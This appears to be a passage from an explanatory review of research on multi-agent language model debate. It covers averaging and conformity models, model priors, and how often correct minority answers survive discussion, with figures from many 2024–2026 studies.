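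Debate sometimes scores higher than a vote. When Choi and colleagues gave the agents different professional roles, two rounds of debate scored 84.2% on the medical questions, against 82.4% for a vote. On school mathematics, though, the same kind of debate scored 80.3%, against 93.7% for a vote.

### What can make debate favour the truth

Debate doesn't change expected correctness in this model because agents give right and wrong answers equal weight. If correct answers had more weight, expected correctness would rise. To test this, Choi and colleagues locked in any agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate. This method preserves every correct minority answer, but it only works if the software is given the correct answers in advance.

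Two more practical versions used the majority as a guide. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. In the other, they adopted the majority answer with a probability of 30%. These versions scored 75.2% and 75.8%, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the 76.9% for a plain vote. They also put a correct minority at a disadvantage, because they protect or spread only the majority's answers.

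Weighting answers by confidence could give correct answers more influence without anyone knowing in advance which answers are correct. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) modifies the tally so that each answer adds its agent's stated confidence instead of one, and proves that expected correctness then rises if confident answers are more often right. Suppose the five agents with tallies of 3 and 2 attach a confidence of 0.8 to correct answers and 0.4 to wrong ones. Their expected belief in the correct answer rises from 0.6 to about 0.65 in one round. If they were more confident when wrong, that belief would fall.

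Language models often express high confidence in wrong answers, so Zhu and colleagues trained their models to report confidence more accurately and to use it when revising answers. With Qwen, debates between the trained models scored 0.2 to 3.9 points higher than a plain vote on eight benchmarks. Confidence may not explain all of that gain. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the confidence version scored 35.0%, while a version trained without a reward for accurate confidence but given more varied starting answers scored 35.3%.

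More varied starting answers also help, by making it more likely that at least one is correct. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept five, choosing as many distinct ones as possible. With Qwen, this raised the share of debates that began with at least one correct answer from 79% to 91%. The selection doesn't change how the agents revise their answers, so agents who start with a rare correct answer still have to persuade the majority.

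Whether a minority answer can win depends on what agents get from each other's messages. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, contrast the neutral model with a 2025 analysis by Hu and colleagues, in which a debate can beat a vote if at least one initial response fits the truth better than any alternative. That analysis assumes that agents treat the content of a response as evidence and update on it correctly, whereas agents in the neutral model only tally responses, so a proof and a lucky guess count equally. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proposes training agents to judge the debate for themselves, and shows that expected correctness rises if their judgement tends to favour the truth.

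The neutrality theorem also applies only when there is a fixed list of options to count. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that the theorem therefore doesn't cover open-ended creative tasks, where debate may improve quality.

### When a consensus is accurate

If a minority loses to a more accurate consensus, the group is better off. When agents make independent errors, as Golub and Jackson assume, the influence weights determine how accurate the consensus is. If every error is zero on average and has the same variance σ², the variance of the consensus is

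σ² (π_1² + π_2² + … + π_n²).

With five equally weighted agents, this variance is σ²/5. In the star with the influential hub it is 0.36σ², so the five agents are only as accurate as about 2.8 equally weighted ones. Adding outer agents hardly helps if the hub spreads the same 0.4 of its weight among them. The hub's influence stays at 5/9, so even with an unlimited number of outer agents, the group would be only as accurate as about 3.2 equally weighted agents. The star therefore fails their condition for accuracy in large groups, which is that the largest influence weight shrinks to zero as the group grows.

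An agent can have most of the influence even if only one other agent reads it. In another example from Golub and Jackson, the agents form a line. Each gives 0.9 of its weight to the agent before it and 0.1 to the agent after it, except that the first agent keeps 0.9 for itself. Only agent 2 reads agent 1, but in a long line agent 1 has 8/9 of the influence, because every other agent takes most of its opinion from the agent before it.

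The independence assumption matters just as much. If every agent's estimate is too high by the same amount b, any weighted average is also too high by b, whatever the influence graph, because the weights sum to one.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how large the shared part is. They asked 15 open-weight models to make rough numerical estimates for 529 questions, and collected about 2.5 million answers. For a typical model, errors that it repeated every time it answered the same question made up 91% of the variance in its errors. They convert this share, ρ, into an effective number of independent answers,

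N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of agents. For thirty agents running the same model, the result is about 1.1. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error of a single agent by a median of 1.7%. With independent answers that weren't biased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. The agents came to agree without getting closer to the truth.

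Using different models helps somewhat. In the same data, answers from different models had an error correlation of 0.59, so thirty of them are equivalent to about 1.7 independent answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families gave the equivalent of about 2.2 independent votes when they judged how pairs of sentences relate. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy.

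Disagreement doesn't prove independence either. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) distinguishes weakly correlated errors, which averaging can cancel, from a spread of estimates. Five estimates that are all too high may differ widely, but their average will still be too high.

Shared errors can also leave a correct answer in the minority before any debate begins. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. So on about 14% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer but the majority vote did not select it.

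## Do language model agents behave like averagers?

The averaging model predicts that agents will agree and what position they will agree on. Experiments with language models mostly support the first prediction but often contradict the second. Groups often converge on the model prior, which is the stance the underlying model tends towards regardless of where the agents started.

### Twenty agents, eighty rounds

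Yazici and colleagues ran the most direct test. Each group of 20 agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, discussed one of eight topics for 80 rounds. Each agent started with a random stance (for, neutral or against) and a random character (self-confident or open-minded). Most of the influence graphs were random, and a few were rings or fully connected. In each round, an agent received its own and its neighbours' last messages, along with a reminder of the weights it should use.

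The agents came close to agreement. In 315 experiments with stated weights, the standard deviation of the agents' final opinions averaged 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 108 experiments, the prompts still described agents as self-confident or open-minded but gave no numbers for self-weight, and the standard deviation was twice as large, at 0.165. Even these agents typically ended within about one step of their group's average on the seven-point scale used to score messages, where a step is 0.167. Some of the agreement in the experiments with stated weights came from telling the agents how to average. Nobody does this in an ordinary debate, so the larger figure is probably a better estimate of how far apart agents would end up there.

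The speed of convergence fitted the eigenvalue formula in about 110 experiments, but the forecast of the final stance was much less accurate. Yazici and colleagues averaged the starting opinions using the social influence weights, then sorted forecasts and final opinions into for, neutral and against. The forecast was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. With only two categories, for and against, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

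These percentages alone don't show that starting opinions were irrelevant. The average of 20 random stances is nearly always close to neutral (with equal influence, its standard deviation is about 0.09), so the forecasts barely differed between runs. The typical error of 0.32 mainly reflects groups moving well away from neutral.

A further 150 experiments are more informative because they began with a large majority on one side. Groups that started mostly against bitcoin tended to stay against it, but groups that started mostly in favour could also end up against it. On veganism, groups drifted towards approval instead.

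### A pull towards the start and a pull towards the prior

One reason why real groups might depart from averaging is stubbornness. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model in which each agent keeps returning to its own starting opinion:

x(t+1) = (1 − λ_0) W x(t) + λ_0 x(0).

Here λ_0 is the weight that an agent gives to its starting opinion in every round. (Despite the notation, it is a weight and not an eigenvalue like λ_2.) If λ_0 is zero, this is the DeGroot update. If it is positive, opinions settle at

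x* = λ_0 (I − (1 − λ_0) W)⁻¹ x(0),

where I is the identity matrix. When everyone reads everyone equally, this means that each agent ends at (1 − λ_0) times the group's starting average plus λ_0 times its own starting opinion.

Suppose one of five such agents starts at 1 and the other four start at 0, with λ_0 = 0.2. The dissenter ends at 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36 and the others end at 0.16. Their values never fully agree, but all five answer no if the cut-off is 0.5. The dissenter would keep answering yes only if λ_0 were above 0.375.

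The average of the five opinions stays at 0.2. This holds for any W in the theorem, as long as the average uses the social influence weights and all agents have the same λ_0. Stubbornness can therefore preserve disagreement, but it can't explain why a group that starts mostly in favour of bitcoin ends up against it.

A pull towards a model prior can. If b is the prior and λ_b its weight, the update becomes

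x(t+1) = λ_avg W x(t) + λ_0 x(0) + λ_b b,

where the three weights λ_avg, λ_0 and λ_b sum to one. Once opinions settle, the influence-weighted average, A, must reproduce itself. Averaging with W doesn't change it, so if A_0 is its starting value,

A = λ_avg A + λ_0 A_0 + λ_b b,

which gives

A = (λ_0 A_0 + λ_b b) / (λ_0 + λ_b).

The starting opinions thus have weight λ_0/(λ_0 + λ_b) in the long-run average. If agents aren't stubborn at all, that weight is zero, and they all end at b even if the pull towards it is weak.

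This could explain why the averaging model correctly predicts how fast the agents converge but gets their final answer wrong. Suppose λ_0 = 0 and λ_b = 0.02. Each round then multiplies the slowest-fading disagreement by 0.98|λ_2| instead of |λ_2|. If |λ_2| is 0.8, the halving time falls from 3.1 rounds to 2.8, which would be hard to notice in noisy data. But after 80 rounds, only about 20% (0.98^80) of the group's original distance from the prior is left. Yazici and colleagues didn't fit such a term, so they haven't tested this explanation.

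### How much the starting opinions count

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, fitted an update rule to discussions among groups of 30 agents. The agents, which ran on small open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, wrote social media posts about climate change, vaccines or gun control. Before each post, an agent read up to ten earlier posts by its neighbours. A separate model scored every post between −1 and 1 by comparing it with one text for the statement under discussion and one against it. For each model and topic, they fitted eight versions of the rule to 24 discussions and tested them on eight others.

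Adding a prior reduced the error in the predicted group average by 81–88% for Llama and 56–66% for Qwen. Gemma's reduction was in between, except on climate change, where the simpler rule already did well and the prior slightly increased the error.

Adding stubbornness to the averaging rule barely improved its predictions, even though every prompt repeated the agent's assigned stance. Giving more weight to like-minded neighbours changed the prediction error by a few per cent at most, and made no measurable difference once the rule included a prior.

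The fitted weights for Llama on climate change show how little the starting opinions mattered:

| What the next opinion depends on | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent's current opinion | 0.653 |
| Its neighbours' average opinion | 0.018 |
| Its own starting opinion | 0.020 |
| The model prior, at 0.675 | 0.309 |

The starting opinions' share of the long-run average is 0.0203/(0.0203 + 0.3086), or about 6%. Moving all 30 agents' starting opinions from one end of the scale (−1) to the other (1) raises the formula's long-run average from 0.57 to 0.70, a difference of only 0.12 before rounding.

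The same ratio ranges from 0 to 12% across the nine combinations of model and topic. It is only a rough guide for seven of them, because their fitted rule also gives more weight to like-minded neighbours, so the influence weights shift as opinions change.

Neighbours had more influence in some of the other groups. For Qwen on vaccines, their weight was 0.17, compared with 0.22 for the prior. But for several combinations, the best predictions came from a rule with no social influence, in which each agent drifts towards the prior on its own. Agents can evidently come to agree because they run the same model, without persuading each other. So convergence alone isn't good evidence that agents are averaging.

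Probine and colleagues warn that the fitted prior can also include effects of the prompts and the scoring method, in addition to the model's view of the topic. For instance, the software scored an agent's instructions until the agent made its first post, then scored its posts. If instructions and posts score differently for the same stance, this switch would look like a pull towards a prior. Noisy scores for the starting stances would also make those stances seem less important than they are.

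The prior also did little to improve predictions of the variance within a group. It helps explain where the average ends up, but is much less useful for explaining how many dissenters remain.

### Confidence beyond every starting opinion

Neither averaging nor a pull towards the starting opinions can make a group more confident than its most confident member was at the start. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu show that groups of language models exceed this limit.

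In one experiment, three agents read a list of symptoms, and each gave its five most likely diagnoses, with probabilities. The agents were connected in a ring, so each read one other agent's answer and explanation, and they revised their answers five times. The experiment covered ten cases and three models, with three runs of each combination. In one run with Llama 3.1 70B, the agents began with nearly identical beliefs, and the probability they gave the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93.

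To explain this, Pokharel and Dantu give each agent a hidden anchor, its own fixed prior. If agent i reads agent j, the update is

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + c [x_j(t) − x_i(t)] + a_i [b_i − x_i(t)],

where b_i is the anchor, a_i is the strength of its pull and c is the strength of the neighbour's pull. Each x_i is now a list of probabilities, one per disease. Setting a_i to zero gives averaging, and replacing b_i with the agent's first answer gives the Friedkin–Johnsen model. An anchor outside the range of starting opinions can pull the group out of that range.

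The researchers fitted the rules to two runs of a case and used them to predict the changes in the third. In the table, a score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than predicting the average change every time.

| Model | Runs that exceeded the starting range by more than 0.10 | Score for averaging | Score with hidden anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 0.05 | 0.44 |
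| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 0.13 | −0.94 |

Hidden anchors clearly improve predictions for only one model, and they make predictions much worse for gpt-oss. But averaging doesn't predict any of the models well. Its best score is 0.13, so it leaves most of the round-to-round change unexplained.

The anchors are uncertain. Each run has only five revisions, and for 46% to 87% of the agents, depending on the model, the data are compatible with no anchor. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that they infer the anchors from the answers and have not found them inside the models.

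Answers may also leave the starting range because an agent treats a peer's agreement as new evidence. On a yes-or-no question with even odds beforehand, two independent sources that each put the probability of yes at 0.6 together justify 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. Copies of one model are far from independent, so agents that reason this way will become overconfident, but this explanation doesn't require a hidden anchor. It also fits the COVID run, in which the agents agreed from the outset. Having an agent repeatedly reconsider its own answer without seeing anyone else's could distinguish the two explanations. A hidden anchor should still raise its confidence, but there would be no peer agreement to do so.

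Rising confidence also doesn't mean that a group is finding the right answer. The Llama groups left the starting range most often and had the lowest final accuracy, at 43%, compared with 57% for each of the other two models.

### When averaging fits well

Averaging describes agents' behavior much better in the experiments from *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Groups of five agents started from five different stances and discussed the question "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds. With DeepSeek V3, the fitted DeGroot model reproduced the opinions almost exactly, with a total squared error of 0.009. The error was 0.11 for Qwen2.5 and 1.10 for Mistral Large, the highest of the five language models.

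Much of the explanation is probably that Noah is fictional. Training would not lead a model to favour one view of an invented person, but it may well have given the model a stance on vaccines or bitcoin. The prompt also told agents to "Combine others' messages with your previous opinions", which is close to telling them to average, and the experiments with stated weights showed that such instructions can increase agreement.

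The test was also easier to pass because He and colleagues measured how well the model fitted the same discussions they had used to estimate its weights. Five agents have 20 free weights between them, and 20 rounds provide 95 new opinions to fit. Many of those opinions may help little in estimating the weights, because once all agents hold the same opinion and stop changing it, every possible W predicts the next round perfectly. A group that agrees early will therefore fit the DeGroot model well, whatever caused the agreement.

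Even a model that fits well may not show who influenced whom. In the DeGroot estimates for a group of five different models, DeepSeek V3 gave 76% of its weight to Qwen2.5 and none to itself. In the Friedkin–Johnsen version, where agents also kept their first message in view, DeepSeek gave no weight to Qwen2.5 and 34% to itself. One extra message is unlikely to have changed the influences so completely. Probine and colleagues likewise found that estimating a separate weight for every link brought little or no improvement on new discussions.

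So the two sets of results don't really conflict. Averaging can describe agents that have no view of their own on a topic and are told to combine what they read, but it is a poor guide to a debate on a question where the model already leans one way.

### A consensus that drifts through misreading

A group can also end up far from its starting average when its agents have no prior about the topic. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) had agents discuss an invented policy question and stored each agent's belief as a number outside the language model. The model turned that number into a message, a second call to the same model scored the message between 0 and 1, and a fixed formula moved the listeners' beliefs towards the score.

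When the researchers made all 20 agents highly open to influence, averaging theory predicted a consensus near the starting average of 0.50. The actual consensus was 0.50 with GPT-5.4 and 0.44 with GPT-5.4 mini, but 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. The formula treated all messages alike, so the shift away from 0.50 had to come from how the models wrote and read them.

The misreadings were too small to be obvious. For all four models, the correlation between the speaker's belief and the listener's reading of it was between 0.94 and 0.97. But small errors in one direction add up. If agents read every message as 0.02 lower than the speaker meant and adopt what they read, the group's beliefs drop by 0.02 with each exchange and by 0.4 after twenty. When Akbar and colleagues made some of the agents stubborn, final beliefs closely matched the Friedkin–Johnsen predictions,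 because the constant pull back to the starting beliefs kept the errors from accumulating.

In an ordinary debate, the same model writes, reads and revises the answers, and nobody records its beliefs separately. If the consensus shifts toward one side, a researcher therefore can't tell whether the model favours that side or systematically misreads the other. Either way, a minority answer's chance of surviving depends on the direction of the shift.

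### Following the majority

When agents choose between fixed options, they can also depart from averaging by exaggerating the majority. If 60% of the group holds answer A, an agent that copies a random member picks A 60% of the time. An agent with strong conformity, which readily drops its own answer for the one its peers display, may pick A much more often.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied groups of 50 agents choosing between two neutral options. At each step, one randomly chosen agent read a list of the others' current choices and picked an option. It saw no arguments, and the prompt did not ask it to agree. Groups running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus became unanimous in all 20 runs, while groups running the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

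For most models, the probability of choosing A followed the curve

P(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where m is the share of agents holding A minus the share holding B, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If it is below 1, the group hovers around an even split. Above 1, one side pulls ahead. A β of 3.75 reproduces how quickly GPT-4 Turbo groups reached agreement, and with that value a 60% majority gives an agent an 82% chance of joining it.

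*Science Advances* later published a version of this work. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026) reported on it and two related preprints for the psychology news site PsyPost. One preprint, by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, adapts a conformity experiment from the 1950s. Models that answered simple visual questions perfectly on their own began to give wrong answers after reading that a group had chosen those answers.

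The other preprint covers opinions on which models do have a preference. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Their curve has one extra term:

P(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

A positive h means that the model favours A, and a negative h means that it favours B. This term plays the role of the prior in the averaging rule, but it can affect a group quite differently. Even a weak prior wins in the long run under averaging if agents aren't stubborn, whereas a majority can hold out against the prior when conformity is strong.

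### From a slight preference to a biased consensus

Conformity can also turn a weak preference into near-unanimity. Suppose an agent facing an evenly split group picks A 55% of the time. If β is 0.5, the group settles with about 60% of its members choosing A. If β is 2, about 98% do. The preference is equally strong in both cases, but when β is higher, each small lead for A does more to raise the next agent's chance of choosing it.

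In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa applies the same kind of curve to debates and relates β to design choices. In this version,

β = (strength of conformity × number of agents read) / temperature.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, raises β. So do more readers per message and stronger conformity. A biased consensus becomes likely once β passes roughly 1, though in a small group the change is gradual because of chance differences between agents.

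Okawa tested this with choices that have no correct answer, such as picking the letter O or I, or assigning tasks to Jane or John. At low temperatures, a small built-in preference was enough to bring groups close to unanimity. Raising the temperature weakened the effect. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents choosing investments showed the same pattern. At low temperatures, they settled on portfolios dominated by US shares within one or two rounds, and the returns were worse.

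Some of the near-unanimity at low temperature would happen without any conformity. A model that picks A 55% of the time at a temperature of 1 would pick it 88% of the time at 0.1, even if it read nobody else's answer. Okawa's conformity estimates for the GPT models on the Jane-and-John task were also negative, meaning that the models tended to move away from the majority. The near-unanimity may therefore reflect copies of a model all giving their most likely answer.

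Mixing models with different preferences weakened the consensus, as the theory predicts. On a scale from −1 (unanimity for one option) to 1 (unanimity for the other), groups of three identical agents ended between −0.7 and 0.5 as the researcher varied the built-in preference. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek ended between −0.5 and 0.2.

### When a minority can win

A minority can win if the model's prior favours its answer. The size it needs depends on how strong the prior and conformity are. The next table shows the share of agents that must start with A for the group to end up favouring A, using the curve with β = 2 and assuming a large group in which all agents read each other's answers.

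| Preference for A (h) | Chance of picking A when the group is evenly split | Starting share that A needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Over 50% |
| 0.1 | 60% | Over 40% |
| 0.2 | 69% | Over about 29% |
| 0.3 | 77% | None |

In the last row, A wins even if no agent holds it at first. Agents occasionally pick A because of the prior, and the majority for B is too weak to stop it from spreading. For β = 2, this happens when h is above 0.27. Below that, a large enough majority for B can last for a very long time, even though an agent asked alone would tend to choose A.

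The experiments by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues include all these outcomes. In one, 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". They consistently converged on self-identification when they started evenly split. When only 15 agents started with self-identification, it won in some runs and lost in others. It lost in virtually every run when only five started with it. The same model always favoured renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the starting split. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, always favoured self-identification, so the result depends on the model as well as the question.

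According to the fitted curves, a majority opposed to the prior could persist on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Dolan attributes such outcomes to a false majority that forms in early interactions. But in these experiments the researchers created the opposing majorities, either by choosing the starting split or by adding agents that never changed their answer.

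Those unyielding agents could have a lasting effect. On the gender question, the researchers added 35 of them to a group of 50 ordinary Gemma agents. The ordinary agents switched to the option that the model disfavours and kept it after the researchers removed the 35. On renewable energy, the 50 ordinary agents went back to favouring renewables once the unyielding agents were removed, even when there had been 225 of them.

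## What happens to minority answers in language model debates

When a question has a checkable answer, researchers can see whether a debate removes wrong answers or right ones. In one such study, a single round of debate removed nearly all dissent but hardly changed the group's decisions. Most of that dissent also disappeared when agents reconsidered alone, so conformity explains only part of the loss.

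### Seven judges and 600 programs

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven language models from seven providers judge whether 600 short programs were correct. Other language models had written the programs as answers to standard coding problems. Shu determined whether each program was correct by running it on its problem's full set of tests.

The judges first gave verdicts without seeing each other's. In each of three further rounds, every judge saw the other six judges' latest verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and decided again. The software hid the judges' names and shuffled their order. The majority verdict was the group's decision.

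Many programs dropped out along the way because the software couldn't read a verdict in some judge's reply. These are the results for the 291 programs that stayed in for every round:

| Round | Programs with a unanimous verdict | Verdicts changed since the previous round |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.5% | – |
| 1 | 95.2% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.1% |

The majority's accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.4% in the first round, a gain of two programs out of 291, and then stayed there.

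In the blind round, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and on 16 of those at least one judge had the right verdict. After three rounds of debate, the majority was wrong on 22 programs, and the judges were unanimous on all of them. So a correct minority prevailed on at most two programs and disappeared on at least 14. These minorities had already lost the blind vote, but the debate also removed the dissent that might have led someone to check the program. In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection, writing that "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

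Shu stresses that two-thirds of the blind errors came with a split vote, which could have served as a warning. But about 60% of all blind votes on these programs were split, and the majority was wrong on about 9% of the split votes and 7% of the unanimous ones, so a split alone was a weak warning. A narrow split was a much better warning. Across all 600 programs, the blind majority was right on 65.3% of the 4–3 votes and 85.5% of the others.

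A smaller test on 141 mathematics problems showed the same pattern. Unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2% in one round, and the number of unanimous wrong verdicts rose from one to seven.

### How much agreement forms without peers

When judges changed their verdicts in the first round, 96.3% of the changes went towards the majority among the peers they had just read. Dissenters therefore made nearly all of the changes, but the figure doesn't show whether conformity was the reason. With only two possible verdicts, a dissenter that changes its verdict for any reason joins the majority.

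To find out why, Shu reran the first round from the same blind verdicts but varied what the judges saw. The comparison covers 280 programs with readable verdicts in every version.

| What each judge saw | Unanimous verdicts | Share of the full debate's increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (blind round) | 43.2% | – |
| A request to take a second careful look, with no peers | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% | 69.0% |
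| The peers' real verdicts without reasoning | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| The peers' real verdicts with reasoning | 93.9% | 100% |

Almost 80% of the increase in unanimity therefore occurred without any social influence. Adding the peers' verdicts raised unanimity by another 6 percentage points, and adding their reasoning raised it by 4.3 more. Persuasion may not explain all of that last increase, because the reasoning also made the prompt longer.

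A second look can have such a large effect partly because one careless verdict is enough to break unanimity among seven judges. If judges correct their own slips, unanimity can jump even though few verdicts change. Only 10–12% of verdicts changed in each of the four versions. The 79.6% figure measures unanimity, not the survival of correct minorities, which could do better or worse when judges reconsider alone.

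The random verdicts are harder to interpret. Shu found that 89.5% of the changes in that version went towards the random majority and concluded that judges follow whatever labels they see. But each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct". When six such verdicts have a majority, it is "correct" about 99% of the time, so a general drift towards "correct" would produce nearly the same result. The table shows that random verdicts left the judges less unanimous than no verdicts at all, which is better evidence that labels matter.

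The judges also differed greatly in how often they changed their verdicts. GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts after reading its peers, while GPT-4o-mini changed 24.1% and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. The judges' ranking by this rate was almost the same with random peers. In the averaging model, a judge that rarely changes its verdicts has a high self-weight and therefore more influence, whether or not it is accurate.

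### The programs that dropped out

The 291 programs aren't a random sample of the 600. Unreadable verdicts had removed 277 programs after the first round of debate. In the blind round, the judges had split 4–3 on 31.1% of the dropped programs, compared with 3.7% of the programs that stayed. The blind majority was right on 70.8% of the dropped programs and 92.0% of the others.

The results therefore come mostly from easy cases and largely omit the contested ones, where a minority answer matters most. Shu follows the same programs from round to round, which avoids one error the missing cases could cause. Comparing all 600 programs before the debate with only those that remained afterwards would have overstated the rise in unanimity by about 13 percentage points.

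One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 early dropouts. Without it, unanimity among the other six judges rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round, so the rise doesn't depend on the judge with the most failures. This check covers only 298 programs, so it still leaves out about half of the original set.

Twelve programs with a 4–3 blind vote made it through the first round of debate, and ten of them moved to 6–1 or 7–0 in that round. This suggests that contested cases converge quickly too, but twelve programs can't show how the 86 narrow splits that dropped out would have moved.

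### Agents inside right and wrong majorities

Logic puzzles let researchers follow individual agents more closely. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which each character is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. Agents had to work out every character's role from the characters' statements.

Most teams had three agents, often running models of different ability. Each agent first assigned all the roles alone. The team then discussed the characters one at a time. The agents took turns arguing about the character's role, and each then decided whether to change its answer. For every discussion, the researchers could record whether an agent began in the majority or the minority, and whether its answer was right before and after.

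Agents that began in a correct majority ended up correct over 97% of the time, whichever model they used. Agents that began in a wrong majority corrected themselves far less often: 34.4% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5 mini, and only 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of its teams. These figures describe agents that shared an error with others, so they show how hard it is for a correct minority to convert a wrong majority. They don't measure how often a lone dissenter gives up a correct answer.

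Wu and colleagues report that agents in the minority kept a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. If agents simply followed the majority, those in the minority would give up right answers and often correct wrong ones. The researchers attribute the difference to agents' bias towards their own starting answers. Right answers may also be easier to defend in a logic puzzle, because agents can check them against the characters' statements.

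Debate raised the share of agents with a completely correct solution from 35.3% to 77.1% on puzzles with four characters, and from 22.7% to 44.9% on puzzles with eight. In the neutral model, by contrast, discussion leaves expected correctness unchanged. But comparing accuracy before and after debate doesn't separate the effect of good arguments from that of spending longer on the puzzle, and the results with code show that a second look can have a large effect.

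The mix of models in a team also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite corrected itself at clearly different rates in different teams, so a designer cannot measure a model's tendency to conform in one team and assume it will be the same in another.

### One well-informed agent

A single agent can have a large effect if it has better information than the others. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, ran debates among three copies of the same model and gave a relevant passage to one, two or all three. The passages were either true and supported the right answer, or false and supported a wrong one. No agent was told to deceive. The experiments used three open-weight models.

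True information spread further than false information on WinoGrande, a test of common sense in which an agent chooses which of two words fits a sentence. Giving a true passage to one agent produced 48–81% of the improvement from giving it to all three. Giving a false passage to one agent produced 25–28% of the decline from giving it to all three. The gap was smaller on factual questions that take several steps to answer, at 27–50% for true passages and 8–35% for false ones, and one of the three models showed no gap.

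This shows that a group can use information that only one member has, which a group of pure conformists couldn't do. It isn't quite a test of minority answers, though, because some of the uninformed agents may already have agreed with the informed one.

Becker and colleagues also compared debate with a vote among agents that received the same false passages but never talked. When one agent in three had a false passage, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On questions about moral judgement, debate that ended in a vote was 7 to 12 percentage points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded peers that would otherwise have outvoted it. When two or all three agents had a false passage, debate was up to 24 points better, though not for every model and task.

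When two of the three agents were misinformed, part of this recovery may have come from the third agent, whose answer started out in the minority. But groups also recovered when all three agents had the false passage, so discussion must have helped in other ways too.

Peers adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24–62% of cases when that agent spoke last, compared with 0–17% when it spoke first. In debates where agents take turns, a minority answer's chance of being adopted may therefore depend on speaking order, which is unrelated to the answer's quality.

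### The same minority with a different answer

What happens to a minority can depend on which answer it holds, even when its size and network are the same. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, placed 100 agents running Gemini 1.5 Flash in ten networks. The agents were asked whether the financial benefits of green energy made them feel positive about it, and answered yes or no. They saw the percentages of their neighbours that agreed and disagreed with them, but no arguments.

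At the start, 20% of the agents held one answer and 80% held the other. The researchers ran each combination ten times, for up to 25 passes through the group. A minority that began with yes disappeared in every run in all ten networks, usually within four or five passes. A minority that began with no survived every run in three of the networks, including the one where every agent read all the others. In two more networks, it survived in 50–60% of runs.

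A separate test explains much of the difference. Agents that had answered yes to this question switched half of the time when 55% of their peers disagreed, while agents that had answered no switched that often only when 95% disagreed. An agent in a 20% minority typically faces about 80% disagreement, which is enough to change a yes but not a no.

The network's structure mattered only for the answer that agents gave up less readily. On a lattice, where agents read only their nearest neighbours' answers, the "no" minority disappeared in every run, after 4.8 passes on average. Some "no" agents probably happened to have almost only "yes" neighbours, and once they switched, the remaining "no" agents near them faced more disagreement. In the fully connected network, every "no" agent faced the same 80% majority, so none was more outnumbered than the others. The opposite happens when agents follow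 a simple majority. A fully connected network then removes a minority in one round, while a sparse ring can preserve it.

Models also differ in what share of their peers must disagree before they switch answers. GPT-4o-mini typically switched when only 40–50% of its peers disagreed, so it sometimes left a majority to join a minority.

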